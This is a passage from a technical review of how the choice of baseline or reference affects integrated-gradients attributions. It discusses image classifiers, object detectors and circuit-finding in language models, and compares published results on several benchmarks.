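| Integrated gradients in each layer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The problem comes from the multiplication step, which lacks completeness. The references can't be the cause, since all three rows use the same ones. Applying integrated gradients to that step makes it complete, because it multiplies each factor's change by the average of the other factor's reference and actual values. For factors u and v with references u′ and v′, the two shares are (u − u′)(v + v′)/2 and (v − v′)(u + u′)/2, which add up to uv − u′v′.

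Ancona and colleagues also saw the problem in a trained network. DeepLIFT closely matched integrated gradients in most of their experiments, but not in an LSTM that classified film reviews. An LSTM's gates multiply activations together, and Ancona and colleagues advise against using this version of DeepLIFT on networks that do this. Transformers also multiply activations, both in attention and in gated units like SwiGLU, so the same warning applies to language models.

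### Letting the input decide

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject Sundararajan and colleagues' advice to choose a baseline with a near-zero output. They argue that the reference input x′ alone should set the baseline for the whole explanation. The explanation then accounts for the change from y(x′) to y(x), whatever the value of y(x′).

Their main example is DETR, a model that finds objects in photographs and outputs a class score and box coordinates for each one. An image classifier often gives a near-zero probability for a black image, but DETR still outputs boxes with nonzero coordinates. Searching for an image that produces zero coordinates would mean running the network backwards, which Cui and Fan consider almost impossible. Even if someone found one, it might not give a zero class score.

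Cui and Fan also criticise ODAM, an earlier method for object detectors that multiplies hidden activations by their gradients. This amounts to one step of integrated gradients from a hidden baseline of zero, and nobody knows which input, if any, would produce zeros throughout that layer. They consider this a fundamental flaw, and it does prevent a user from relating the explanation to a comparison between two images. But with enough steps, attributions from zero would still add up to G(a) − G(0), so a zero baseline doesn't in itself make the attribution from the hidden layer to the output wrong.

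To test their method, Cui and Fan applied it to DETR on 1,194 photographs from the COCO dataset, with a black image as the reference input. They attributed each output to the activations at two depths: the output of ResNet (the image network at the start of DETR) and the output of the encoder, which comes later. They used 256 integration steps, or 2,000 when the sum of the attributions differed from the change in the output by more than half of that change.

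| Output | ODAM | Cui and Fan, ResNet | Cui and Fan, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 0.983 | 0.271 | 0.029 |
| Class score before conversion to a probability | 15.85 | 2.66 | 0.50 |
| Left edge of box | 344.9 | 95.9 | 29.3 |
| Top edge | 160.3 | 59.0 | 19.0 |
| Right edge | 176.7 | 98.7 | 30.1 |
| Bottom edge | 341.4 | 48.7 | 15.0 |

The researchers ran a similar test on VGG, an image classifier, with 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 256 steps. They attributed the class score to the activations at each of five stages, where stage 5 is closest to the output. They compared the results with those of a single-gradient method, a version of LayerCAM that they modified to keep negative gradients.

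| Stage | Modified LayerCAM | Cui and Fan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.28 | 0.184 |
| 2 | 8.11 | 0.103 |
| 3 | 7.32 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 5.97 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.134 |

With propagated baselines and exact integrals, every error in Cui and Fan's columns would be zero. The errors they report are therefore numerical, but they can still be large. One error in a probability was 0.271, even with consistent baselines and 2,000 steps for the hardest cases. Cui and Fan suggest that errors shrink towards the output because fewer nonlinear layers remain, but they acknowledge that stage 5 of VGG doesn't fit this pattern.

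The experiments are weaker evidence about the baseline itself, because ODAM and LayerCAM differ from the proposed method both in starting from hidden zeros and in taking only one step. Cui and Fan concede that the difference in baselines makes the comparison with ODAM not strictly appropriate. Integrating from hidden zeros with the same 256 steps would have separated the effect of the baseline from that of the number of steps. By completeness, the errors should also have been small when measured against G(a) − G(0).

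The method also needs an output that exists for both images. Some detectors return a varying number of boxes, so a box found in the photograph may have no counterpart in the black image, in which case there is no change to explain. Cui and Fan list this as a limitation and suggest explaining an earlier, fixed set of activations instead.

They found that heatmaps based on later layers match the visible objects better, and attribute this to the network extracting features gradually. They consider the explanations from all layers equally valid because all have small errors. But each layer's heatmap is computed along its own straight line, and in the two-input example above, changing only the path moved a third of a unit of credit from one hidden unit to the other with no error in the total. Some of the difference between their heatmaps could come from the paths. Computing conductance at every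 layer along one line of images would remove the differences caused by the paths and leave only the effect of the layer.

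## Which input should be the reference?

Any reference input gives every layer a consistent baseline when it is propagated through the network, so layer consistency can't help a user choose one. The attributions sum to the change in the network's output whether the reference is a photograph of a microscope or a black image. Researchers have proposed several other criteria, some about the reference input itself, such as whether it looks empty to a person, and others about the network's output for it.

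### An output near zero

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the network's score for the baseline is close to zero. The attributions then add up to the input's score, and a reader can treat them as shares of it without thinking about the baseline. This matters most when people use the score as a quantity, such as an estimated insurance premium.

But many inputs pass the check, and they can divide the same output differently, as the baselines (0, 0) and (0, 2) did for x_1 · x_2.

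This can happen in far more ways with image classifiers. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant". If that image were the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, the attributions would partly describe the microscope.

The criterion also works for only one output at a time. A classifier's probabilities sum to 1, so no image brings all of them close to zero. If a black image scores near zero for "elephant", it must score higher for some other label, and a user explaining that label would need a different baseline. Cui and Fan, whose object detector outputs box coordinates as well as scores, reject all output-based criteria.

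### An input without signal

Because of the microscope problem, Sundararajan and colleagues also require the baseline to convey "a complete absence of signal", so that the features that appear in the attributions belong to the input and not to the baseline. A black image meets this requirement, as does an image of random noise, though they note that black may show edges more cleanly. For text, they replace each word's embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the network, with a vector of zeros. In a translation network, they keep the embeddings of the start and end markers and set the rest to zero.

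The black image and the zero embedding need different justifications. A black image is a valid input that people recognise as empty, but no text produces an embedding of zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the zero embedding by observing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

The main objection is that an input can look empty to people and still be informative to the network. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that separates black images from white ones. A black image is the clearest possible example of its class, yet all its attributions are zero with a black baseline.

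Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025), in *Unlearning-Based Neural Interpretations*, show the same effect in photographs. When they altered the brightness or saturation, integrated gradients from a black image missed dark parts of objects, such as the hull of a boat. Other fixed baselines also had problems. A blurred baseline did badly on blurred photographs, and a noisy one gave very different attributions to neighbouring pixels of the same object.

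Geiger (2025) argues that in medicine, an input of zeros often has no sensible meaning. For example, no living patient has a potassium level of zero, so that value doesn't represent a missing blood test.

Even for images, zero and black can be different baselines. Tan rescaled the MNIST digits so that pixel values ran from −0.42 to 2.82. On that scale an image of zeros is dark grey, 13% of the way from black to white.

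### Maximum uncertainty

Tan distinguishes baselines that are uninformative to people, such as a black image, from those that are uninformative relative to a dataset, such as the mean, and argues that a baseline should be uninformative to the model. The proposed measure is the entropy of the predicted probabilities p_1, …, p_C over C classes:

H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_C log p_C)

Entropy is 0 when the network is certain of one class and highest when it gives every class the same probability, 1/C. Tan's baseline is the input that produces the highest entropy, which a computer can search for by repeatedly changing an input in the direction that raises the entropy. The search doesn't depend on the input to be explained, so one search is enough for each network.

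Tan first tested the idea on artificial tables of data in which only some features determined the label, so the right explanation was known. The networks classified every example correctly. Tan then tried baselines that set all features to the same value, varying that value across the whole range of the data. The attributions came closest to the right explanation when the baseline was near the point of highest entropy.

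MNIST has no known right explanations, so Tan combined the results of several attribution methods as a substitute. In two networks the entropy peaked near zero, and the best baselines were there too. In two others the peak was far from zero, and the best baselines moved in the same direction, though they were more scattered. Zero may often work because it happens to be close to the point of greatest uncertainty for some networks. But agreement with a combination of other methods is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

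Different class scores can also produce equal probabilities. With three classes, the scores (0, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5) both give each class a probability of ⅓. If a user wants to explain a class score of 7, a baseline with the first set of scores leaves 7 to divide among the input features, and a baseline with the second leaves 2. Many different images may produce equal probabilities, and the criterion doesn't exclude adversarial images of the kind that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about. It also can't be applied to a model that predicts a single number, such as a price, because the model has no class probabilities.

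*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses a predicted distribution as the reference instead of an image, namely the uniform distribution, in which all classes are equally likely. The method computes a path from the network's prediction for the original image to this distribution, then alters the image step by step so that the network's predictions follow the path. At each step, it multiplies the change in each pixel by the gradient for that pixel, and it sums these products over the steps.

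To plan the route, they take the square root of each probability. The squares of these roots sum to 1, so every distribution becomes a point on a sphere, and the route is the shortest arc between two points. With two classes, the halfway point between a 98% prediction and a 50% one is 80%. A straight line between the probabilities would give 74%.

The last image in the series is the baseline, and it is different for every photograph. The search may stop before the prediction is uniform. The attributions add up to the difference in class score between the photograph and this last image, so a user has to check both the numerical error and how far the final prediction is from uniform. When Martino and Tschiatschek limited how much the image could change per step, the numerical error typically fell but the final predictions were further from uniform.

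The search also had to be set up to favor smooth images and smooth changes, because without this it produced speckled images and its test scores were worse. So the choice of reference still involves an assumption about what images should look like.

One of Martino and Tschiatschek's tests restores pixels to a blurred image in order of attribution and checks whether the network's confidence rises in line with the size of the attributions. On ResNet-18, an image classifier, FRInGe scored 0.597 and ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.443. But in a simpler version of the test, which mainly measures how well the pixels are ordered, FRInGe scored 0.492 and a method that gradually blurs the photograph scored 0.563. They suggest that blurring the test images favoured that method. Because FRInGe changes the reference, the path and the smoothness of the images, we can't tell from its scores how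 much the uniform reference contributed.

### An image the network has unlearned

Choi and colleagues want a baseline that is specific to each image and contains none of the features the network relies on. They first change the network's weights by one step in the direction that most increases its error on the image, so that it partly unlearns that image. To make the baseline, they then adjust the image until the original network's prediction for it matches the altered network's prediction for the unadjusted image.

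They argue that the baseline should be close to the image, because a long path can pass through regions where the output rises and falls erratically. On ResNet-18, the correlation between position along the path and the network's confidence was 0.97 for their method and 0.69 for integrated gradients. In a test that inserts pixels in order of attribution, their method scored 0.64 and integrated gradients scored 0.26.

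However, the adjustment is very small. Choi and colleagues limit its length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, to 0.25. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if all of them changed equally, each would change by 0.0006. Adversarial examples are also defined by a tiny change that sharply lowers a network's confidence. Choi and colleagues report that their baselines can visibly erase important features, but the size limit leaves most of the photograph in the baseline. The attributions therefore explain why the network is more confident about the photograph than about a near copy. A feature that the search does not change gets zero attribution, even if the network depends on it.

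### A neutral prediction from real data

In *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, Hentschel (2026) starts from the question the explanation should answer. Hentschel takes the standard question to be why the model outputs f(x) for this input rather than its average output over the data, f_0 = E[f(X)], called the neutral prediction. A suitable reference must produce f_0 and should also resemble the data. The paper is about Shapley values, but Hentschel has also applied the principle to integrated gradients.

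The mean input often fails the first requirement because of the Jensen gap. In Hentschel's simulated example with two features, the mean input is (0, 0) and its prediction isn't neutral, so attributions computed from it add up to the wrong total.

An input constructed to give exactly f_0 can fail the second requirement. In 2021, Izzo, Lipani, Okhrati and Medda used a similar approach for classifiers, constructing a single artificial reference on the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another. In Hentschel's example, a neutral point constructed in the same way lies far from most of the data. It is also only one of many inputs that produce f_0. These inputs generally form a curve or surface, which Hentschel calls the neutral manifold.

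Hentschel therefore uses real data points whose predictions are close to f_0, calculates the attributions with each one as the reference, and averages the results. If the predictions for these points average f_0, the averaged attributions add up to f(x) − f_0.

Expected Gradients has the same total when it averages over the whole dataset, but it can divide it differently. Suppose the model is x_1 · x_2 and the data consist of (0, 0), (1, 3) and (2, 3). The outputs are 0, 3 and 6, so the neutral prediction is 3. For the input (2, 3), whose output is 6, integrated gradients gives:

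| Reference | x_1 | x_2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input (1, 2) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| All three data points | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Neutral data point (1, 3) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Artificial neutral point (2, 1.5) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Shapley values are the same here, because the two methods agree on a product of two inputs.

The mean input gives a total of 4, although the output is only 3 above average. Averaging over all the data corrects the total but still gives x_2 a credit of 1. All of that credit comes from the comparison with (0, 0), whose output is far below average. The data point with an average output has the same x_2 as the input, so x_2 can't explain the difference between them. By this reasoning, Expected Gradients gets the total right but divides it wrongly. Hentschel says more cautiously that the two sets of references "answer different counterfactual questions".

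The last row shows why the reference should come from the data. The artificial point also has an output of 3, but using it as the reference assigns all the credit to x_2 instead of x_1.

Few data points have predictions exactly equal to f_0, so Hentschel selects a fixed number of the closest ones, then shifts the selection until its average is as close to f_0 as possible. Suppose five predictions differ from f_0 by −1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 4, and the user wants three references. The three closest are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.43. Shifting down to −1, 0.2 and 0.5 brings the average to −0.1. One reference is now further from neutral, but the total is off by only 0.1. This procedure gives the same references each time, unlike a random sample of the data.

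Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also dispute that Expected Gradients should weight all baselines equally, in *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution*. Each baseline is consistent across layers on its own, so a weighted average is too, as long as every layer uses the same weights. The attributions then add up to the activation minus its weighted mean over the baselines.

For a classifier, Hentschel subtracts the mean of the class scores from each score and defines the neutral prediction as the average of these centred scores over the data. Using the same references for every class makes each feature's attributions sum to zero across the classes, so a feature that counts in favour of some classes must count against others. This needn't hold if each class has its own references.

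But the neutral prediction depends on whether we average log-odds or probabilities. If a two-class model gives one example even odds and another a log-odds of 4, the average log-odds is 2, which is a probability of 0.88. The average probability is 0.74. These averages define different neutral sets, and the user has to choose between them. Hentschel chooses scores because they keep the additive identities exact.

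A second weakness is that there may be few neutral data points. If a model predicts either very high or very low values, hardly any examples lie near the average, and those that do may be unusual. Hentschel recommends widening the selection in such cases and reporting how many references remain and what their average prediction is. The method also controls only the references, not the points constructed from them. Shapley values combine features of the input with features of a reference, and the result may be unrealistic even if both are real. Points along the straight line in integrated gradients may be unrealistic too.

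### From the input to a hidden layer

Once any of these criteria has produced an input, a forward pass on that input can supply baselines for the hidden layers. A user may also want to apply the criteria directly to a hidden layer, where the baseline in the formula used by Apollo Research is a point in activation space, but most of them don't carry over well.

The criterion that a baseline should produce a near-zero output applies to one number, but the next layer has many units. For example, if two sigmoid units compute σ(z) and σ(−z) from the same activation z, their outputs always add up to 1, so no value of z brings both close to zero. The criterion can work if the target is a single output of the whole network, but even then many activation vectors may satisfy it.

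Absence of signal doesn't work as a criterion for choosing a baseline in hidden layers, because people can't recognise a vector of hidden activations as empty. The zero embedding is a partial exception, since embeddings are already activations inside the network. One argument for it is that unimportant words have short vectors, but that argument is about how training shapes embeddings, and applying it to later layers would need separate evidence.

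A user can apply maximum uncertainty directly to hidden layers, because the remaining layers turn any activation vector into predicted probabilities. The user could search each layer for the vector whose predictions have the highest entropy. But the vector found in one layer generally wouldn't map to the vector found in the next, so the consistency gap would return. FRInGe's uniform distribution doesn't itself provide activations, so a user has to run the final image through the network to get them. The unlearning method also needs a forward pass from its adjusted image.

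Hentschel's method supplies a set of hidden baselines, one for each neutral data point, and averaging over them keeps the layers consistent. But the data points are neutral only for the network's output. In the example above, a hidden unit that computes ReLU(x_2 − 2) has activations of 0, 1 and 1 for the three data points, with a mean of 0.667. Its activation for the neutral point (1, 3) is 1, so attributions to the previous layer explain the unit's difference from 1 rather than from its mean.

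A user could instead choose a separate set of neutral data points for each hidden unit, matching that unit's mean. The units would then have different references, and the credit passed back through several layers would no longer sum to the right total. Expected Gradients avoids this trade-off because the full dataset matches every unit's mean.

### Is there one correct reference?

Each reference makes the attributions answer a different question of the form "why this output and not that one?"

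| Reference | Question |
|---|---|
| Black image | Why does the photograph score higher than a blank picture? |
| Mean input | Why does the output differ from the output for average feature values? |
| Whole dataset | Why does the output differ from the average, compared with all the data? |
| Input of maximum entropy | Why does the network favour this class when it could have been undecided? |
| Unlearned image | Why is the network more confident than it is about a slightly altered copy? |
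| Neutral data points | Why does the output differ from the average, compared with cases that receive an average output? |

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they describe the reference as the answer to "compared to what?" They consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two disagreeing methods is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. On this view, researchers should report their reference rather than look for the right one.

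Hentschel accepts that every set of references answers some question and asks only whether it is the one the user had in mind, although the paper's title calls the proposed references canonical. The paper also allows other neutral levels, such as a decision threshold. Suppose a bank approves loans above a score of 0.7, the average score is 0.8, and an applicant scores 0.6. The bank refuses the loan because the applicant missed the threshold by 0.1, but attributions measured from the average would explain a shortfall of 0.2. Martino and Tschiatschek likewise allow references other than the uniform distribution, such as a tie between two classes, which would suit someone who wants to know why a network chose one class over the other.

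The case for a correct reference is stronger once the user has fixed the question. A user who asks why an output is above average and then uses the mean input as the reference has made a mistake, because the attributions sum to the wrong total. But even a precise question may not settle how to divide the total. In the product example, the points (1, 3) and (2, 1.5) both have an average output, but using them as references gives opposite answers. Hentschel prefers (1, 3) because it occurs in the data, which makes the explanation depend on the dataset as well as the model. Someone who wants to know only how the model computes its output could reasonably object to that.

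Choosing a reference is harder for explanations between hidden layers, because the user may not have a particular output in mind. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token at each position in a text. A reference that is neutral for one of these outputs may not be neutral for another, so a graph of connections built from such references would depend on the output used to choose the references.

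## How much does the baseline change the results?

In a test on an image classifier, replacing a black baseline with a blurred copy of the photograph almost doubled the score of integrated gradients. In a test on language models, replacing a mean-activation baseline with activations from a similar prompt cut the average error by more than half. Both tests measure whether a method finds the pixels or components that matter to the output, not whether attributions add up from one layer to the next. Their results also depend on how the researchers remove a pixel or component to see if it matters.

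### Black, mean and blurred images

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three baselines on one classifier, ResNet18, with 500 ImageNet photographs: a black image, an image with each colour channel at its mean, and a blurred copy of the photograph.

They scored the attributions with DiffID, which is an insertion score minus a deletion score. The insertion test adds a photograph's pixels step by step, starting with those that have the highest attributions, and records the classifier's average confidence in the label. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order. If the attributions are good, confidence rises early during insertion and falls early during deletion, so a higher DiffID is better. In the main experiment, integrated gradients with a black baseline scored 0.256 for insertion and 0.097 for deletion, a DiffID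 of 0.159. Both tests show the classifier unnatural images, and the subtraction should cancel distortions that affect both scores.

The baseline test gave these DiffID scores:

| Method | Black | Mean | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

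The methods differ only in the path from the baseline to the photograph. Guided Integrated Gradients changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first instead of following a straight line. Kim and colleagues propose Spectral Integrated Gradients, which breaks the difference between the baseline and the photograph into patterns and adds the strongest first, so large shapes appear before fine detail.

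Each method has a different best baseline, so the test doesn't show that one baseline is best in general. The path also matters much less with some baselines than with others. The spectral path scores 0.189 higher than the straight line when both start from black, but only 0.010 higher when they start from the blurred copy, possibly because the blurred copy already contains the large shapes that the spectral path adds first.

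The baseline can account for gains that seem to come from a new path. In the main experiment, Blur Integrated Gradients, which gradually sharpens a blurred copy, scored 0.312 on the same classifier, about twice the 0.159 that integrated gradients scored from black. But in the other experiment, integrated gradients scored 0.304 when it also started from a blurred copy. Most of the advantage seems to come from the starting point, though the two experiments may have used different photographs and amounts of blur.

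The choice of which output to explain can matter about as much as the choice of baseline. Kim and colleagues explained the probability of the label. When they instead explained the class score before its conversion to a probability, the DiffID of their own method fell by an average of 0.129 over nine combinations of dataset and classifier. Changing the baseline moved the DiffID of integrated gradients by up to 0.147.

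### What the maps look like

Researchers usually display image attributions as a map in which brighter pixels have larger attributions. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares these maps for several baselines. With a black baseline, the map for an image of a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the animal.

The maximum distance baseline is one of several alternatives to a single-colour baseline. It gives each pixel the allowed value farthest from its actual one. If values run from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.3 has a baseline of 1 and a pixel at 0.7 has a baseline of 0. No pixel equals its baseline, but the baseline contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it doesn't represent missing information.

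Using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline removes detail without imposing a colour, but the attributions then emphasise edges. Blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so that pixel gets little credit. With random noise as the baseline, a few pixels match their baseline values by chance and get no credit. Averaging the attributions over many noise images removes these gaps.

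They thought that training images, blurred copies of the photograph, and noise centred on the photograph all gave reasonable maps when used as baselines. But they showed only four photographs and warned that a map can look right and still be wrong. To demonstrate this, they altered MNIST so that the brightness of the top left corner of each image encoded the digit. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate, and removing the corner confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected Gradients highlighted the corner, but an edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced a more plausible map by outlining the digit.

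### When the test and the method share a baseline

Removal tests don't rely on what looks right, but they need a value to replace each removed pixel. This value plays the same role as a baseline, and a method has an advantage if its own baseline matches that value.

The reason is easiest to see in a linear model. If pixel i has weight w_i, its attribution is w_i × (x_i − b_i), which is exactly how much the output falls when the pixel changes from x_i to b_i. Attributions from a black baseline therefore rank the pixels correctly for a test that turns pixels black, but not necessarily for one that turns them grey.

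Take the output 2x_1 − 3x_2 for two pixels with brightness 0.8 and 0.2:

| Baseline or replacement value | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Each number is both a pixel's attribution under one baseline and the fall in output when that baseline's value replaces the pixel. x_1 matters more when the test turns pixels black, while x_2 matters more when it turns them grey. Each test therefore ranks the matching baseline first.

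Sturmfels and colleagues saw signs that a removal test can favor baselines that resemble its replacement pixels. In 1,000 correctly classified photographs, they replaced the pixels with the highest attributions, using either mean or blurred values, and measured how quickly the score of the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines, but the blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring. The researchers left for future work whether noise baselines would gain in the same way from a test that replaces pixels with noise.

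They also tried removing a box around the centre of each map's brightness. All the baselines then performed similarly, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. Objects in photographs tend to be near the middle, so even a random map tends to put the box over the object.

The same problem could affect the 2026 comparison, because Kim and colleagues don't state which values replaced the removed pixels. If they used blurred values, part of the blurred baseline's lead would come from that choice.

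Removal also creates images unlike the classifier's training images, so its confidence may fall because the images are strange rather than because they lack important pixels. One remedy, called ROAR, is to remove the pixels from the training images too and train a new classifier. But ROAR can make a correct attribution method look bad. If two features carry the same information and the original classifier uses only one, the method identifies that one, but the new classifier can use the other and lose little accuracy. Kim and colleagues used ROAR and another test designed to avoid such problems, but only to compare attribution methods, not black, mean and blurred baselines for the same method.

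### Baselines in language models

Researchers who study language models often look for circuits, which are small sets of components (usually attention heads or MLPs) and connections responsible for a particular behaviour. To test a component, they can use activation patching, which replaces its activation with the value it takes for a different prompt and measures how the output changes. This requires a separate run of the model for each component or connection, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its attention heads and MLPs.

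Attribution patching approximates all these effects with a single set of gradients. It multiplies the difference between each activation and its baseline by the gradient for the original prompt. Integrated gradients makes the estimate more accurate by averaging gradients from several points.

The baseline is often a counterfactual prompt, which resembles the original but has a different answer, as with "The teacher" and "The teachers". The baseline activations all come from one run of the model on that prompt, so they are propagated baselines and there is no consistency gap.

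This baseline focuses the explanation on the difference between the prompts. A component that signals only that a verb should come next has about the same activation for both, so it gets little credit, though it could get a lot with a baseline of zero.

When a text had no counterfactual partner, Marks and colleagues used zero as the baseline. They had rewritten each activation vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features, plus a fixed vector and an error term. Their baseline sets the feature weights and the error to zero, which leaves the fixed vector, so it is a nonzero point in the model's activations. The fixed vectors were trained separately for each part of the model, so there is no reason for one layer's vector to map to the next layer's, and there will generally be a consistency gap.

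The zero baseline was still useful. In one experiment, a classifier learned to predict people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. Marks and colleagues used attributions from zero to find the features that mattered, and a person picked out the ones related to gender. Removing those raised the classifier's accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5%. The gap didn't matter here because they scored each feature by its effect on the final output and didn't need to pass credit from layer to layer. They didn't test another baseline on the same task.

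*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) always used a counterfactual prompt as the baseline. It took five steps along a straight line between the embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompts, and calculated the gradients for all components at each step. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those from attribution patching with a single gradient.

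A single gradient fails completely for one common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions after a change. The divergence is zero for the original prompt and can't be negative, so it is at a minimum there and all its gradients are zero. Attribution patching therefore gives every connection a score of zero with any baseline, even though the gradients are nonzero at points between the two prompts.

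### Mean or counterfactual activations

In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that explain language models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran attribution patching with both counterfactual and mean activations as baselines. The two runs used the same gradients and differed only in the activation differences multiplied by them. Unlike counterfactual activations, mean activations generally leave a consistency gap.

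They judged each circuit by giving every connection outside it the value from the counterfactual prompt. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remained:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is the difference in score between the correct answer and the counterfactual prompt's answer. Suppose this difference is 3 in the full model, −1 when every connection takes its counterfactual value, and 2 when only the circuit keeps its original values. The circuit's faithfulness is then (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

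They calculated faithfulness for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and plotted it against size. The area between this curve and 1 is the circuit-model distance, and 0 is the best score. A method that recovered nothing until it included every connection would score 0.75, because its curve would stay at 0 up to the 50% measurement and then rise in a straight line to 1 at 100%. Random rankings scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

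The table gives the distances for attribution patching with each baseline, and for two versions of integrated gradients with counterfactual baselines. One version follows a straight line at the input, and the other follows a new line in each layer.

| Task and model | Mean | Counterfactual | Line at the input | Line in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
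| Names, Qwen-2.5 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Names, Gemma-2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Names, Llama-3.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Colour questions, Gemma-2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Colour questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
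| Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

On the public test set, the counterfactual baseline did better than the mean in all 11 rows, with an average distance of 0.075 compared with 0.191 (lower is better). On a private test set, it did better in 10 of 11. The exception was the easy science questions with Llama-3.1, where the distances were 0.20 for the counterfactual and 0.19 for the mean. On the public test set they were 0.11 and 0.28, so results for a single task can change a lot between test sets.

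This result isn't evidence that layer consistency improves circuits, because the counterfactual baseline, which did best, is also the replacement value in the test, as in the image tests. Mueller and colleagues expected the result for this reason, and because counterfactual prompts isolate the difference that the task is about. They also learned a baseline for each component that harmed the model's predictions as little as possible when substituted, and it did about as well as the mean overall. Testing circuits with mean replacements would show how much of the counterfactual baseline's lead comes from matching the replacement value. The benchmark doesn't include a zero baseline, so it doesn't show whether zero or the mean works better in hidden layers.

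Mueller and colleagues ran one test that doesn't depend on a replacement value. They trained a small model to perform the names task with a known circuit, then estimated how often each method scored a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. Attribution patching did slightly better with the mean (0.78) than with the counterfactual prompt (0.73). But exact activation patching scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores, so this one model is weak evidence for either baseline.

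### A line at the input or in each layer

Both versions of integrated gradients in the table use activations from the same counterfactual run as their baseline. Their baselines are therefore consistent across layers, and comparing the two versions tests the effect of the integration path.

Neither path is clearly better on circuit-model distance. The line in each layer did better in four rows, the line at the input did better in three, and they tied in four. The largest differences were on the science questions with Llama-3.1, where the line at the input did much better. The differences there were nearly the same on the private test set.

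The line at the input did better on the benchmark's other measure, the area under the faithfulness curve, averaging 1.56 compared with 1.30 for the line in each layer. Circuits score higher on this measure when they leave out components that work against the correct answer, so the score can exceed 1. The line at the input is also faster, because a single series of runs covers every layer.

But when the straight-line path is drawn at the input, the scores may not add up even within one layer. Conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step, whereas Hanna and colleagues multiply the average gradient by the total change. The results generally differ if an activation changes faster in some parts of the path than in others.

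The two-input network used earlier to compare paths shows the effect. Between the reference input and the actual input, h_1 rises by 2, h_2 rises by 1 and y rises by 2. The output responds to the hidden units only in the second half of the line, so its average gradient with respect to each is 0.5.

| Method | h_1 | h_2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Line in the hidden layer | 1.333 | 0.667 | 2 |
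| Total change times average gradient | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The attributions in the last row account for only three quarters of the change in the output, even though the baselines are consistent. The output responds to h_2 the whole time h_2 is increasing, but the average gradient also includes the first half of the line, where h_2 is constant.

This shortfall doesn't directly affect the benchmark, because a circuit depends only on how the scores rank the connections. In a competition based on the benchmark, the most effective techniques also aimed to improve the rankings. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

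### The consistency gap remains unmeasured

None of these experiments measured the consistency gap between hidden layers of a trained network, and it can't be inferred from their scores. Multiplying every attribution by ten would make the total ten times too large but leave DiffID unchanged. Completeness also doesn't guarantee a good score. Integrated gradients is complete for all three image baselines, apart from numerical error, but its DiffID ranges from 0.156 to 0.304.

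Measuring the gap for the mean baseline would take only the average activations of two successive layers and one run of the map between them. Dividing each unit's gap by the standard deviation of its activation would show whether the gap is large. In the earlier example of a sigmoid unit with weighted inputs of 0 and 4, the gap is 0.140 and the standard deviation is 0.241, so the gap is 58% of the standard deviation. In a language model, the MLPs are the easiest place to start because they process each token separately. For attention, a researcher would need texts of equal length and a separate average for each position.

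Measuring the gap would not show whether it changes which connections look important. A researcher could test this by ranking the connections twice, first using each layer's mean activations as baselines and then using the activations produced by running the mean embeddings through the network. Both sets of baselines start from the mean embeddings, but only the second is consistent across layers. If both rankings used the same path and number of steps in each layer, any difference between them would come from the hidden-layer baselines. Removal tests with several replacement values could then show which ranking was more useful.

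## Should attributions have to add up at all?
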